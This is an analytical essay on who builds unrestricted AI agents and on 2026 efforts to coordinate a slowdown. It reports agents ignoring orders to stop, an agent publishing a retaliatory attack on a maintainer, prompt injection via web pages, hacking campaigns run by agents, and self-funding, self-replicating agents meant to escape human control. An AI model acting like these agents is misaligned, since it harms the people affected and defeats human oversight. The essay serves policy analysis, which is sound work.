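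The rule has since stayed narrow. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and passes those to Opus 5, which has no such limit. Opus 5 is only about two months older, so a blocked customer loses little. Anthropic also charges for many of the requests these classifiers block, to discourage people from probing them.

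A provider would find it much harder to refuse help with building agents. The tennis club's treasurer needs only ordinary programming help to write her scaffold, and someone planning to break into a hospital's network could use the same program. Refusing both would also turn away the many companies that build products on Claude. Post-training a small open model is a little easier to recognise, but so many students and companies do it for harmless reasons that Anthropic allows most of it. Help with pretraining across thousands of chips is easier to refuse, because few customers do such pretraining and most who do are potential rivals.

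That overlap makes the motive easy to question. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect took the original policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the opposite rule. He said the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, and everybody else should have access to it. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing. It might slow the frontier, but another lab could still use the best model to build a better one. The rule would also help followers catch up, which is what people who make the old objection fear.

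Withholding help also hinders safety research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, so the public has less independent evidence about the models that matter most. Meanwhile, a developer who only wants to post-train a small model could get help from an open model such as Kimi K3.

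## Who has built unrestricted agents by late 2026, and why

By 2026 anyone who could rent or download a strong model could build an agent. Premise 4 of the old objection is that some of these people would want to. The worrying developers are those who build unrestricted agents, which have no effective limits or supervision.

A builder may leave out limits because he wants the agent to do his work without interrupting him, as a thief might when he leaves an agent unattended on a hospital's network. Or he may want an agent that nobody controls, including himself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, observe that most people still think of agents as programs that users launch and give goals to. A self-sovereign agent would pay for its own operation and extend it without human involvement, which they consider possible in the near term. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International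 Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, ask who sets an agent's broad goals and conclude that people still do. An agent could be self-sovereign and still have a goal set by a person, who might tell it to earn its running costs and then give up any means of stopping it.

### Companies seeking an edge

Companies want agents that serve their customers, and an agent that seldom asks for approval is more convenient. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Agents that operate a web browser were among the most independent. Users could not easily step in once Perplexity's Comet had started a task, whereas ChatGPT agent asked before making a purchase. Security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself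 as an agent.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for published safety information:

| Safety information | Agents for which they found none, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Tests by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A general safety framework | 10 |
| Guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |

Companies may have guardrails they don't describe, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies for corrections and got substantive comments on only four agents. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found that developers shared plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. Both indexes cover products from known developers, and an anonymous builder has even less reason to publish safety tests.

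Nearly all of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds on one of these models without adding safeguards still has the provider's safeguards, and it can lose access to the model if it breaks the provider's rules.

### Hobbyists and OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free program that Peter Steinberger began in 2025, gave hobbyists an agent that runs all the time on their own computers. Users send it instructions through messaging apps, and it works with almost any language model.

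Most OpenClaw users seem to want a tireless assistant. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked hers to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started wiping the inbox. It carried on after two orders to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the likely cause was that the inbox was too long for the model to read at once, so the program condensed its record of the session and lost her instruction, which existed only in that record.

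Other owners supervise their agents very little. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the library, rejected it. The agent then published an article accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and later posted an apology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covers a claim that another agent removed somebody from a gym's waiting list.

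Moltbook, a social network for agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, made OpenClaw famous. Manifestos against humanity were popular on the site. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

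*Form Without Function* (2026) attributes much of this activity to a routine job that owners add to their agents when they install Moltbook. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows it, which may mean reading some posts and writing one. The agent gets no reward for taking part. The manifestos are therefore poor evidence that anyone wanted agents free of control. The download is more worrying, because whoever controls the file can send instructions to every agent that fetches it.

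*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents objected more often to each other's risky instructions than to harmless ones. These objections probably come from the safety training that developers gave the underlying models. If so, an owner who sets no limits may still get a somewhat restrained agent, unless he picks a model without such training.

### Conviction and show

In April 2023, an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an Auto-GPT agent, to destroy humanity, dominate the world and attain immortality, and let it act without approving each command. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted on Twitter about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and tried to recruit a second agent, which refused to help. It achieved almost nothing. The user put videos of this online, so he probably wanted an audience more than a catastrophe. He also depended on OpenAI for the model.

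*Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, cites ChaosGPT to argue that people "will choose to unleash harmful agents just because". The danger doesn't depend on machines developing goals of their own, since someone can simply ask an obedient agent to do harm. ChaosGPT supports the claim about motive, but the harm it was meant to do never happened.

Some people have more serious convictions, such as effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. But someone can hold that long-run view without wanting to release an agent today. Accelerationists have been far more visible as founders and campaigners against regulation than as builders of unrestricted agents. Someone with such convictions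 inside a leading lab would be more dangerous than ChaosGPT's owner, because they might have access to the best models without their safeguards.

### Agents that earn their own money

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, a 21-year-old developer, announced an agent called Automaton. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains how it works. Each automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing. It can build products or sell services to earn more. It stops if its wallet is empty, and if it makes a profit, it can pay for a copy of itself.

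In the project's description, Sigil Wen promises a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required", which expresses the wish for an agent without a controller about as clearly as any builder has. He also has a business interest, because automatons need computing and he runs Conway Cloud, a service for which he was buying more servers. *Automaton*, by AI Explorer, describes the limits he did include, which are three permanent rules requiring the agent to do no harm, create value and be transparent. A model that misreads a situation could still break them.

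Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that putting more distance between people and AI is bad for the world. He also pointed out that an agent running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is hardly sovereign, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, goes further technically. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and breed successors, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). They run in a sealed part of a processor that can keep a wallet's keys secret even from the person who set the agent up. Some agents have survived and others have died out. In the paper's account, people give agents this kind of independence simply "to earn". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because whoever runs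 the model or the servers can still switch them off.

Whether such agents could spread depends on how many copies each can pay for before its money runs out. Suppose an automaton funds two copies with probability $p$ and otherwise stops without funding any. It then leaves $2p$ copies on average, and if $p$ is 0.5 or less, every line of descendants eventually dies out. If $p$ is 0.6, the probability $q$ that a line dies out is the smaller solution of

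$$q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2,$$

which is two thirds. With ten automatons at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than 2%. A small improvement in earning power could therefore turn a curiosity into something that keeps growing, at least until the copies compete for the same customers. Pplware describes ways for an automaton to earn money but gives no figure for what any has earned.

Many agents with wallets just work for somebody. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent belonging to the developer Roland Bewick rented a server, bought AI credits with bitcoin and set up a second agent. That agent does marketing for Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallets, as Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* reports.

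### Criminals

Criminals have no reason to limit what an agent does to other people, but they want it to bring back the money or data. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026) summarises a study by the security company CrowdStrike of four previously unknown attackers who had left their agents' software in publicly readable folders between May and August 2026. One attacker used a supervising agent and an executing agent to break into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and take medical records. A Russian-speaking group could start a seven-stage attack with a single command, and stole customer data from an American software company.

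The least skilled of the four, who knew little about security, downloaded 819 ready-made sets of instructions from public collections and had Claude Code break into government and private networks. CrowdStrike's account does not establish that all four were after money, so some may have worked for a state.

Other criminals use ARTEX, a free network-hacking scaffold that connects to whichever model the user chooses. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's security researchers had seen extortion gangs use it since late August. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes an ARTEX campaign that stole data from South Korean financial organisations, which the company thinks was probably the work of one person in China. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

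### Intelligence services and armed forces

The largest known ARTEX campaign was espionage. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. A main agent, running mostly on a DeepSeek model, assigned tasks to other agents that shared a record of what they had learned.

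According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard. CrowdStrike thinks the group got into about 140 of its targets but confirmed what happened after the break-in at only nine.

As in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a person stayed in charge. The operator stepped in at decision points and supplied old login keys for a Greek government body, which the agent used to read mailboxes. Spies need this control because an agent that strays from its task can expose the operation.

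They also have reason to avoid hosted models, because the providers could watch what they do. The South Korean security firm Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, has experimented with models that run on its own machines.

Evidence about armed forces is more limited. Rickli and Knappe discuss planning, logistics and intelligence analysis as potential military uses of agents, and note that many applications of agents are still experimental. Commanders have an obvious reason to keep control of anything that could start a fight, even in a race with an enemy.

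### Researchers

Researchers build agents, and sometimes remove their safeguards, to learn what the agents can do. Most of these agents have a narrow purpose. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, for example, uses lessons from Moltbook to design ClawdLab, a platform where agents do science.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also part of research, though OpenAI did not mean them to be unrestricted. In November California sued the company, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). These are one side's claims, and the count depends on what California treats as losing control.

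### How many want an agent without a controller

Probably very few developers have built unrestricted agents. There seems to be no survey of them, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) comes closest to a count for agents that use blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. It sorts these agents by how independent they are and how people establish trust in them, and finds that fully autonomous agents that fund themselves are among the rarest. The paper presents this gap as an opportunity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) likewise argues that agents should become "economic peers to humans" and presents their inability to own assets or sign contracts as a problem. More developers may try to build self-funding agents if such agents ever make money.

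Someone can also end up with an uncontrolled agent without wanting one. Yue lost control of hers for a few minutes. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers what would happen to agents whose owners die. If such an agent has sealed keys and a steady income, it could keep running after the only person who cared about its purpose has died.

### Willingness and capacity

The cases suggest a rough ranking of the builders, with 1 as the highest. Willingness means being ready to run an agent without limits or supervision, and capacity means being able to build or obtain a powerful one.

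| Builders | Willingness | Capacity | Usual source of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People acting on conviction or for show | 1 | 7 | Hosted access |
| Builders of self-funding agents | 2 | 6 | Hosted access or open weights |
| Hobbyists | 3 | 5 | Hosted access or open weights |
| Criminals | 4 | 4 | Hosted access or open weights |
| Companies | 5 | 1 | Their own, or hosted access |
| Researchers | 6 | 3 | All of these |
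| Armed forces and intelligence services | 7 | 2 | Open weights, hosted access or their own |

Ranking developers by their willingness to build unrestricted agents gives almost the reverse of ranking them by capability. This supports a common reply to the objection that less cautious developers will build such agents if the leading labs hold back. Criminals are the main group that is both willing and capable. They usually monitor their agents but do not care about the victims, and they are already able to rob hospitals.

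The claim that powerful actors are cautious is true only in a narrow sense. Vapor Panda's operator supervised the agents for the group's benefit, which did not protect the foreign ministries. Perplexity released an agent that users could hardly interrupt. OpenAI spent far more on safety than any hobbyist could, but this did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

The claim that developers willing to build unrestricted agents are weak was true of ChaosGPT, but falling costs are making it less true. CrowdStrike estimates that the planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading that many tokens would have cost $42,000 at GPT-4's original price, and GPT-4 could not have done the job. It costs $420 with a cheap modern model, assuming a price of 30 cents per million tokens. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations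 using AI tools* suggests that the group may have saved more by running models itself.

Lower prices can greatly increase the number of people able to launch a destructive agent, even if no more people want to. Suppose that, of the people who would launch one, 10 can spend at least $100,000, 100 can spend at least $10,000 and 1,000 can spend at least $1,000. If an attack costs $100,000 at first and the price falls tenfold each year, the number who can afford it rises from 10 to 1,000 in two years.

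CrowdStrike similarly thinks that attackers with little skill could, within 12 months, run campaigns as large as those of organised criminals or state-linked groups. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* also quotes its view that small teams will be able to attack many targets at once. The company counted about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that rise may come from better detection, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

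Cheaper agents still need a skilled or at least attentive operator. Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, told iTnews that there was no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop. ARTEX also leaves hundreds of log entries through trial and error, and relies on stolen passwords and unpatched software, so defenders know what to look for. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less attention, and developers are improving reliability because paying customers want it.

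## 2026: attempts to coordinate, and how far they could reach

An agreement among the leading labs would not bind a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent or a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3. If the aim is that nobody builds a dangerous agent alone, coordination has to meet three conditions:

- Coverage: everyone who could build such an agent takes part, or loses the ability to build it.
- Detection: somebody notices when a builder goes ahead anyway.
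- Enforcement: going ahead is impossible, or so costly that hardly anyone tries.

An agreement that covers only some builders achieves less than one might expect because, as in the unilateralist's curse, the agents get built if even one builder goes ahead. If $N$ builders decide independently and each has a 5% chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is $1 - 0.95^N$.

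| Capable builders | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 week |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 2 years |
| 3 | 14% | 79% | 6.5 years |

A rule that cuts the number of builders from 1,000 to 100 hardly changes whether somebody builds an agent. It may still affect when the agent is built and how capable it is, since a builder without good chips or the best model makes a weaker agent.

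Penalties can partly make up for poor coverage. If they lower each builder's yearly chance of making an attempt from 5% to 0.5%, 100 builders are about as likely to produce an attempt as 10 were before. But penalties deter only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences, and a person who would be glad to see AI replace humanity may not care.

### The letter and the evaluators

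On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

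They turned to governments because they believed no company or country could slow AI development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others. A lab could promise to slow down if the others do, provided it can check that they are doing so.

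Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that two things had convinced him to slow down: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue more slowly, which he hoped would gain a year or two for safety research.

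Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public.

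METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. A later post by thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but concluded that the labs were not giving the full employee-like access they had promised.

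Even so, six people inside a company have a far better chance of noticing a secret training run than anyone outside. What they lack is a penalty. Suppose a lab would gain $g$ by breaking an agreement and lose $c$ if somebody caught it, which happens with probability $d$. If the lab cares only about money, it keeps the agreement when

$$d \times c > g.$$

If a company would gain one billion dollars by breaking an agreement and has a 50% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed two billion to deter it. Evaluators raise the chance of discovery. So far the penalty is mostly embarrassment, though that could be expensive for a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

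### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They promised four layers of checks, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists as internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls should also keep models from unintentionally hacking into other systems, as had happened to Hugging Face.

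Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or standard way of testing (*US AI accord*, Business Standard), so a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

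Several powerful people attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. No Chinese developer signed either, though Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which may later become law. Until then, the accord covers six companies, most of which already had safety teams.

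### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes a private agreement on the pace of AI development risky in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing or a bare promise to produce less, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rival labs to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like a promise to produce less, and if a court treated it as one, the law firm doubts that a safety argument could save it. The labs would face less legal risk if they paid for safety research together and each set its own schedule, but that arrangement would not commit any of them to slow down.

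The law gives companies more freedom to share warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats, such as the traces an attacker leaves. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract the AI companies' data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill.

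That exemption would improve detection. If Anthropic had shared the methods and network addresses of the espionage group it banned in 2025, OpenAI or Google might have recognised the same people when they opened new accounts. The information would help little against a group that runs an open model on its own machines.

A broader exemption has little support in Washington. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI says its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no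 waiver, but those talks seem to be about safety measures, not slowing down.

A federal law that set the pace of development would avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring with each other. It could also cover American developers that had signed no agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, to limit how far AI can take over its own development, and to pace progress at the frontier generally. Thezvi supports most of these proposals but expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little.

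### Washington and Beijing

Neither government welcomed the call to slow down at first. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. That charge had some basis. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and act against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. From Beijing, this looks like an offer for both countries to slow down while the United States keeps holding China back.

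Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and a regular dialogue. The two countries planned to exchange testing methods and open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such a line might prevent a war. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry in July, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American attack. A phone call might have helped to explain the accident, but the line would not have kept the agents from getting out.

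The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions such an agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

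Neither side described a way to verify the understanding. An outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer spent an hour reviewing the target or clicked "approve" without looking. The word "major" also excludes smaller operations, and probably espionage like Vapor Panda's. And the understanding concerns armed forces, which already have strong reasons to keep control of their agents.

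Trump said in November that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", a clear change from September. But when Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, he also said that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race. Frudd (2026) adds in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Pentagon had announced on 30 September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

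### Stronger proposals

Before 2026, researchers had already described firmer arrangements. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause certain work if a model fails, and resume only when it meets a safety threshold. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree in advance to pause, or they could share one auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The White House accord is weaker than all of these because its signatories did not promise to pause.

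The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

In 2025 MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

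1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to post-train one. Smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need monitoring.
2. Members locate their AI chips and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can monitor.
3. Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training.
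4. If a state or group goes ahead anyway, members may act to stop it, for example by disabling its chips.

The first rule would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about three times the computation allowed. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations a year, so a secret cluster of that size would need five years of pretraining to reach the limit of $10^{24}$.

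The same 16 chips would still be enough to train an agent. They could repeat DeepSWE's training in 24 days, using at most about an eighth of the treaty's limit on post-training. The builder would also need a base model but could download one, because the draft would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. The treaty would therefore keep unrestricted agents from getting much better, but would not stop people from building them with 2026 models.

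The ban on research exists because training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in two years would match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> today. Better algorithms are harder for inspectors to detect than chips, because they may exist only in a few people's heads.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect the great powers to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and they add a non-proliferation policy to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under that policy, governments would track every advanced chip, and chips would detect their own location and stop working if moved without permission. Labs would guard their model weights against spies and insiders, and developers would build in safeguards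 against misuse and verify who their customers are.

This plan restricts the leading labs less than MIRI's does, because it lets them continue. But it depends even more on nobody publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since one release would undo the work of the guards.

### Chips compared with uranium

Both proposals borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, which has kept the number of states with nuclear weapons to nine. The comparison works much better for pretraining than for agents:

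| | Nuclear weapons | Pretraining a frontier model | Building an agent on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | 64 chips for a week, or none if a scaffold is enough |
| Visibility | Large plants that inspectors can visit | Data centres that draw tens of megawatts | Looks like any other rented server |
| Number of actors | A few dozen states at most | A small number of companies, mainly in two countries | Many thousands of people |

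A developer who publishes model weights still has them, and so does everyone who downloads them, whereas a state that gives away uranium has less of it. Nuclear non-proliferation can also work with slow detection, because a newcomer usually needs years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, while a programmer can write a scaffold for an agent in an afternoon.

### Liberty, power and enforcement

Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers and cost about $640,000. Many universities and medium-sized companies own more than that, and MIRI's draft would require them all to hand over their machines or accept inspectors. The ban on research is a heavier burden, since it would make some mathematics illegal to publish. Supporters answer that governments already restrict research on nuclear weapons, and that people would accept far more if they believed everyone's life was at stake. Most people don't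 believe that yet, and MIRI's team concedes that the political will is missing.

A successful regime would also leave very few builders, which is the point of the calculation with 3, 10 and 100. Those few would then control a technology that everybody else needs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead when he proposed slowing down. A slowdown that keeps the labs in their current order benefits the leader. Amodei's argument may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading labs to set the pace. If a government sets it, people have to trust that government with the power instead, including in countries where they can't vote it out.

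Enforcement is hardest between states. Smugglers have already taken many thousands of chips into China despite American controls, and a treaty would need China's help to count them. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead during one. Thezvi replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Anyone's answer to that question would show whether they oppose a treaty because others would cheat or would oppose it even if everyone complied.

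### Using the delay

Helen Toner, lead author of the 2024 workshop report on agents, opposes non-proliferation for another reason. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, so a government trying to contain that capability has to control smaller and smaller computers, and ends up watching everybody. She would rather treat the lag before a capability spreads widely as an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies would use to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing software with the newest models.

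Her approach accepts that somebody will build the agent (premise 4) and aims to help others contain the damage, which would make premise 5 false. It doesn't require full coverage or Chinese consent. Examples include Anthropic's early release of Mythos to defenders and Z.ai's warnings to organisations before it published GLM-5.3.

How well the buffer works depends on how long it lasts. By AISI's measurements, open models match the leading models' hacking skills after about four to seven months. Browser makers can fix a flaw in days, though their users may take longer to install the fix. In biology there may be no defence, as with a toxin that has no cure. Toner's case against control is therefore strongest where defenders can deploy a defence quickly.

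The two approaches conflict less than the titles suggest. Chip controls, guarded weights and a slower frontier can't stop a capability from eventually spreading, but each can lengthen the lag before it does. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old software and the lag is six months, its patients' records are exposed for a year. Delaying the release of open weights by six months would halve that time.
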